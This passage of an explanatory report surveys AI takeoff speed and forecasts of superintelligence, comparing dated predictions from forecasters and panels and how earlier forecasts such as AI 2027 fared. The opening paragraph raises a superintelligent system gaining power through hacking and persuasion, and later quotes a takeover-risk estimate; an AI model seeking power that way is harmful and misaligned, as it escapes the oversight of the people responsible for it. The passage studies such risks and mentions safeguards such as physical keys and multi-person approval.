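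A software takeoff might then produce a superintelligence before the first new drug had finished its trials. A superintelligence has to be far better than people at planning experiments and interpreting the results, but it doesn't need to have the results already. Kelly's conclusion that his readers can relax doesn't follow if a system can gain power through hacking and persuasion. Luuk accepts that digital routes may be fast and therefore recommends physical keys and approval by several people for the most dangerous actions.

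Industry would probably change more slowly, even if a superintelligence ran the research. A silicon wafer takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced chip factory. If engineers needed twelve rounds of trial wafers to perfect a new manufacturing process, and each round depended on the results of the last, the work would take three years. A superintelligence that learned three times as much from each round would need four rounds, or one year. It could try hundreds of settings on different wafers in every round, and it might find useful measurements to take before the wafers were finished. It would still have to build any new machines the process required.

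Medical trials also have to wait for bodies to respond, and regulators may want to see long-term effects before they approve a treatment. A takeoff could therefore last months in software, a few years in chip manufacturing and longer in the treatment of ageing, because trial participants would have to grow older before anyone could be sure that a treatment worked.

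## The dates each side gives and how earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters more often predict when takeoff will start than how long it will last. Some define the start as the arrival of an automated AI researcher, which could come before general AI, while others define it as the arrival of a system that beats human experts at everything. Two forecasters can therefore give the same year but mean different events.

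### Forecasts from 2026

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, gives some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means that a company would rather rely on the AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

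Christiano told Patel in November that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current trajectory, assuming developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same year closer to 10% than to 1%, and much higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. In his lectures, he said that no quantitative model supports such estimates of takeover risk, so any number is a subjective opinion.

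Ege Erdil, one of the Mechanize essayists, now works at Google DeepMind and expects slower progress. Patel (2026) interviewed him and Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He gives a 10–20% chance that software alone will set off an explosion within three years, perhaps with ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50%.

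Others fall between the two. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, considers a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not. Patel expects "superintelligence by 2030", but The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes his prediction as AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field", which is closer to a demanding definition of general AI.

Larger groups mostly give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and published the results in June 2026 as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey defined general AI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The public forecasting site Metaculus asks about two kinds of general AI, one much easier to achieve than the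 other.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Median or probability | Implied length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Not given by this date alone |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Not given, but this step would follow an automated researcher within months |
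| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | Under a year in those cases |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly over 50% in 2027 | Months, since he also expects superintelligence in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Short, but no figure |
| Patel | November 2026 | As good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Not given |
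| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | Not given |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Not given |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | Not given |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | General AI | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | Not given |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | General AI | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 | Not given |

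Christiano's forecast implies a short takeoff. General AI does not exist yet, so if superintelligence arrives within a year, general AI must arrive within that year too. The Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute medians are compatible with a takeoff of any length.

### How much depends on definitions

The two Metaculus medians are about four years apart, although both come from large groups of forecasters. The easier question mostly requires a system to pass tests of language, school mathematics and game playing. The harder one also requires that the system could assemble a complicated model car if given a suitable robot body. This difference probably explains much of the gap. Wording had an even larger effect in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median dates for two similar-sounding milestones were 69 years apart.

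The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that general AI arrives by 2100. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before then that general AI existed. If it does arrive by 2100, they think it is as likely to come before 2050 as after. Multiplying 80% by one half gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the median date without the assumption would be after 2050.

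Definitions do not explain all the disagreement, however. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. Erdil gives about 20% before 2029 for an explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. The institute's panel gives about 40% by 2050 for AI that beats most professionals in each occupation, which sounds easier than beating the best. If definitions were the main cause of the disagreement, the panel's date should be earlier than the others.

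Comparing medians can also exaggerate a disagreement. Erdil's median is 2040 and Kokotajlo's is 2027, but Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an explosion will produce such AI before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives over 50%. Both told Patel that this was not a huge difference, and that either probability was high enough to require serious planning.

### Why the AI Futures Project moved to 2027

In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. Their forecasts changed mainly because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn that finding and related data into arrival dates.

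| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
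| Run the project's full model and keep only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These methods share much of their evidence, and several use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. The first three leave out any further acceleration from automation, which could make their dates too late.

One weakness of the February date is that it comes from the extreme end of a model that had just made a large error. The full model simulates many possible futures. Lifland and colleagues kept only those in which AI made progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, then took the median date. Even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the fastest in the group, less than 4% of the simulated futures had such a speed-up. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the dates became later.

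Evidence from other companies supports a slower forecast. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examines records of real work at OpenAI and Google and finds that the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

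Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable records, so the two sides are partly extrapolating from different companies. His comparison also covers only a few months.

Mother Jones also reports that most people in the AI safety community still think the most extreme risks are a few years away rather than a few months. Christiano's estimate is consistent with that, since he gives superintelligence only a one-in-three chance of arriving within the year.

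### Goertzel's ten years

The target dates of some earlier forecasts have already passed. In 2006, Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", with the qualification "If We Really, Really Try". By 2009 he had shortened the timeline to seven years, so he was still aiming for 2016. That year, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, but it could only play Go.

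His qualification makes the forecast hard to score, because Goertzel could reply that nobody made the effort he had in mind. The AI Futures Project and Christiano similarly condition their forecasts on there being no slowdown. If developers slow down in 2027 and superintelligence does not arrive, nobody will know whether the forecasts would otherwise have come true.

In 2007, Goertzel also predicted that successes in virtual worlds would shift the field within three to seven years, between 2010 and 2014. The field did shift in that period, but mainly because of AlexNet's success in 2012 at recognising objects in photographs. DeepMind's work on simulated games partly supports his forecast. In 2013 the company described a program that learned to play several Atari games from the images on the screen, and Google bought the company a month later. But the program learned from game scores, without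 the human conversation that Goertzel's parrots depended on.

Goertzel correctly predicted that virtual worlds would be useful, but he misjudged how soon they would lead to general AI. He relied on a design he expected to work and had no measured trend to show how far it had to go. Forecasters in 2026 have many more measurements, but they still have to guess how much further AI must improve to automate research.

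### Panels that expected too little

Many recent forecasts have instead underestimated AI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. He belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and includes his own mistakes.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd, higher than most of the panel: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
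| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above the panel's average: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
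| Large effects on employment or economic output | Most forecasters: none by now | None so far |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians had not fully verified the solution when Todd wrote, but he reports that AI had by then solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd himself had put the chance of a Millennium-type result by the end of 2027 at only 7%.

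Todd identifies two mistakes in his own early forecasts. He often chose a rate halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster one continued. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as a gain of two points rather than a doubling. A score that doubles every four months rises from 2% to 64% in 20 months, while a forecast that adds two points every four months reaches only 12%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, but the linear forecast is far too low by then.

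Company leaders came much closer. Todd found them only slightly too optimistic, and says that someone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done quite well. The deadline for Anthropic's boldest prediction has not yet passed. The company expected "powerful AI", which it describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argues that the prediction is unlikely to come true.

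These results are a reason to move the panel's 2050 date earlier, but they do not show by how much. Most of the forecasts it missed were about benchmarks, revenue and mathematics. It did well at forecasting the wider economy, which has changed little, and its definition of general AI requires ability in every non-physical occupation. The panel could still be right that the remaining abilities will take a long time, even if it underestimated test scores by years.

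### How *AI 2027* has fared

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a rapid takeoff in detail so that people could check it against events. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. For example, a forecaster might give 10% to 2026, 18% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%.

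Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that median had moved to 2028 by publication. Other team members' medians were in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the essay suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". People who treated the scenario as the group's central forecast therefore assumed an earlier date than most members' medians.

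By the project's own grading, events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario places two years after publication would happen a little over three years after it. The newsletter Second Thoughts points out that benchmark scores and data centre construction account for most of this result. AI's contribution to the speed of research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that date, and revenue was 80% of the predicted level.

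Revenue has since exceeded the scenario's forecast. Todd notes that the scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. He also cites a later estimate by the project that overall progress has been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

The poor early result on research speed is the most informative part of the record, because a takeoff depends on that speed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model, largely because it assumed that AI would help less with research before then. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also lowered the odds of full automation before 2028, after a year without unusually fast progress.

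In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead described the changes to their forecasts so far as gradual. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Based on METR's report, the group then concluded that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the original scenario.

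Zvi reports that METR's team also had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Greenblatt's prediction fits the low end of METR's range, where AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times, but it looks badly wrong if METR's central estimate is about right.

Forecasters therefore went from expecting too much help from AI to expecting less, and then back, in about 18 months. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the latest change but worries that some people are overreacting. A forecast that can move by three years after one report from one company should have a wide margin of error.

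In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives about four months after AI first outperforms the best human AI researchers. Benchmark scores, revenue and AI's current help with research all concern the path to general AI and don't test this takeoff, so a good record on them is only weak evidence for the four-month estimate.
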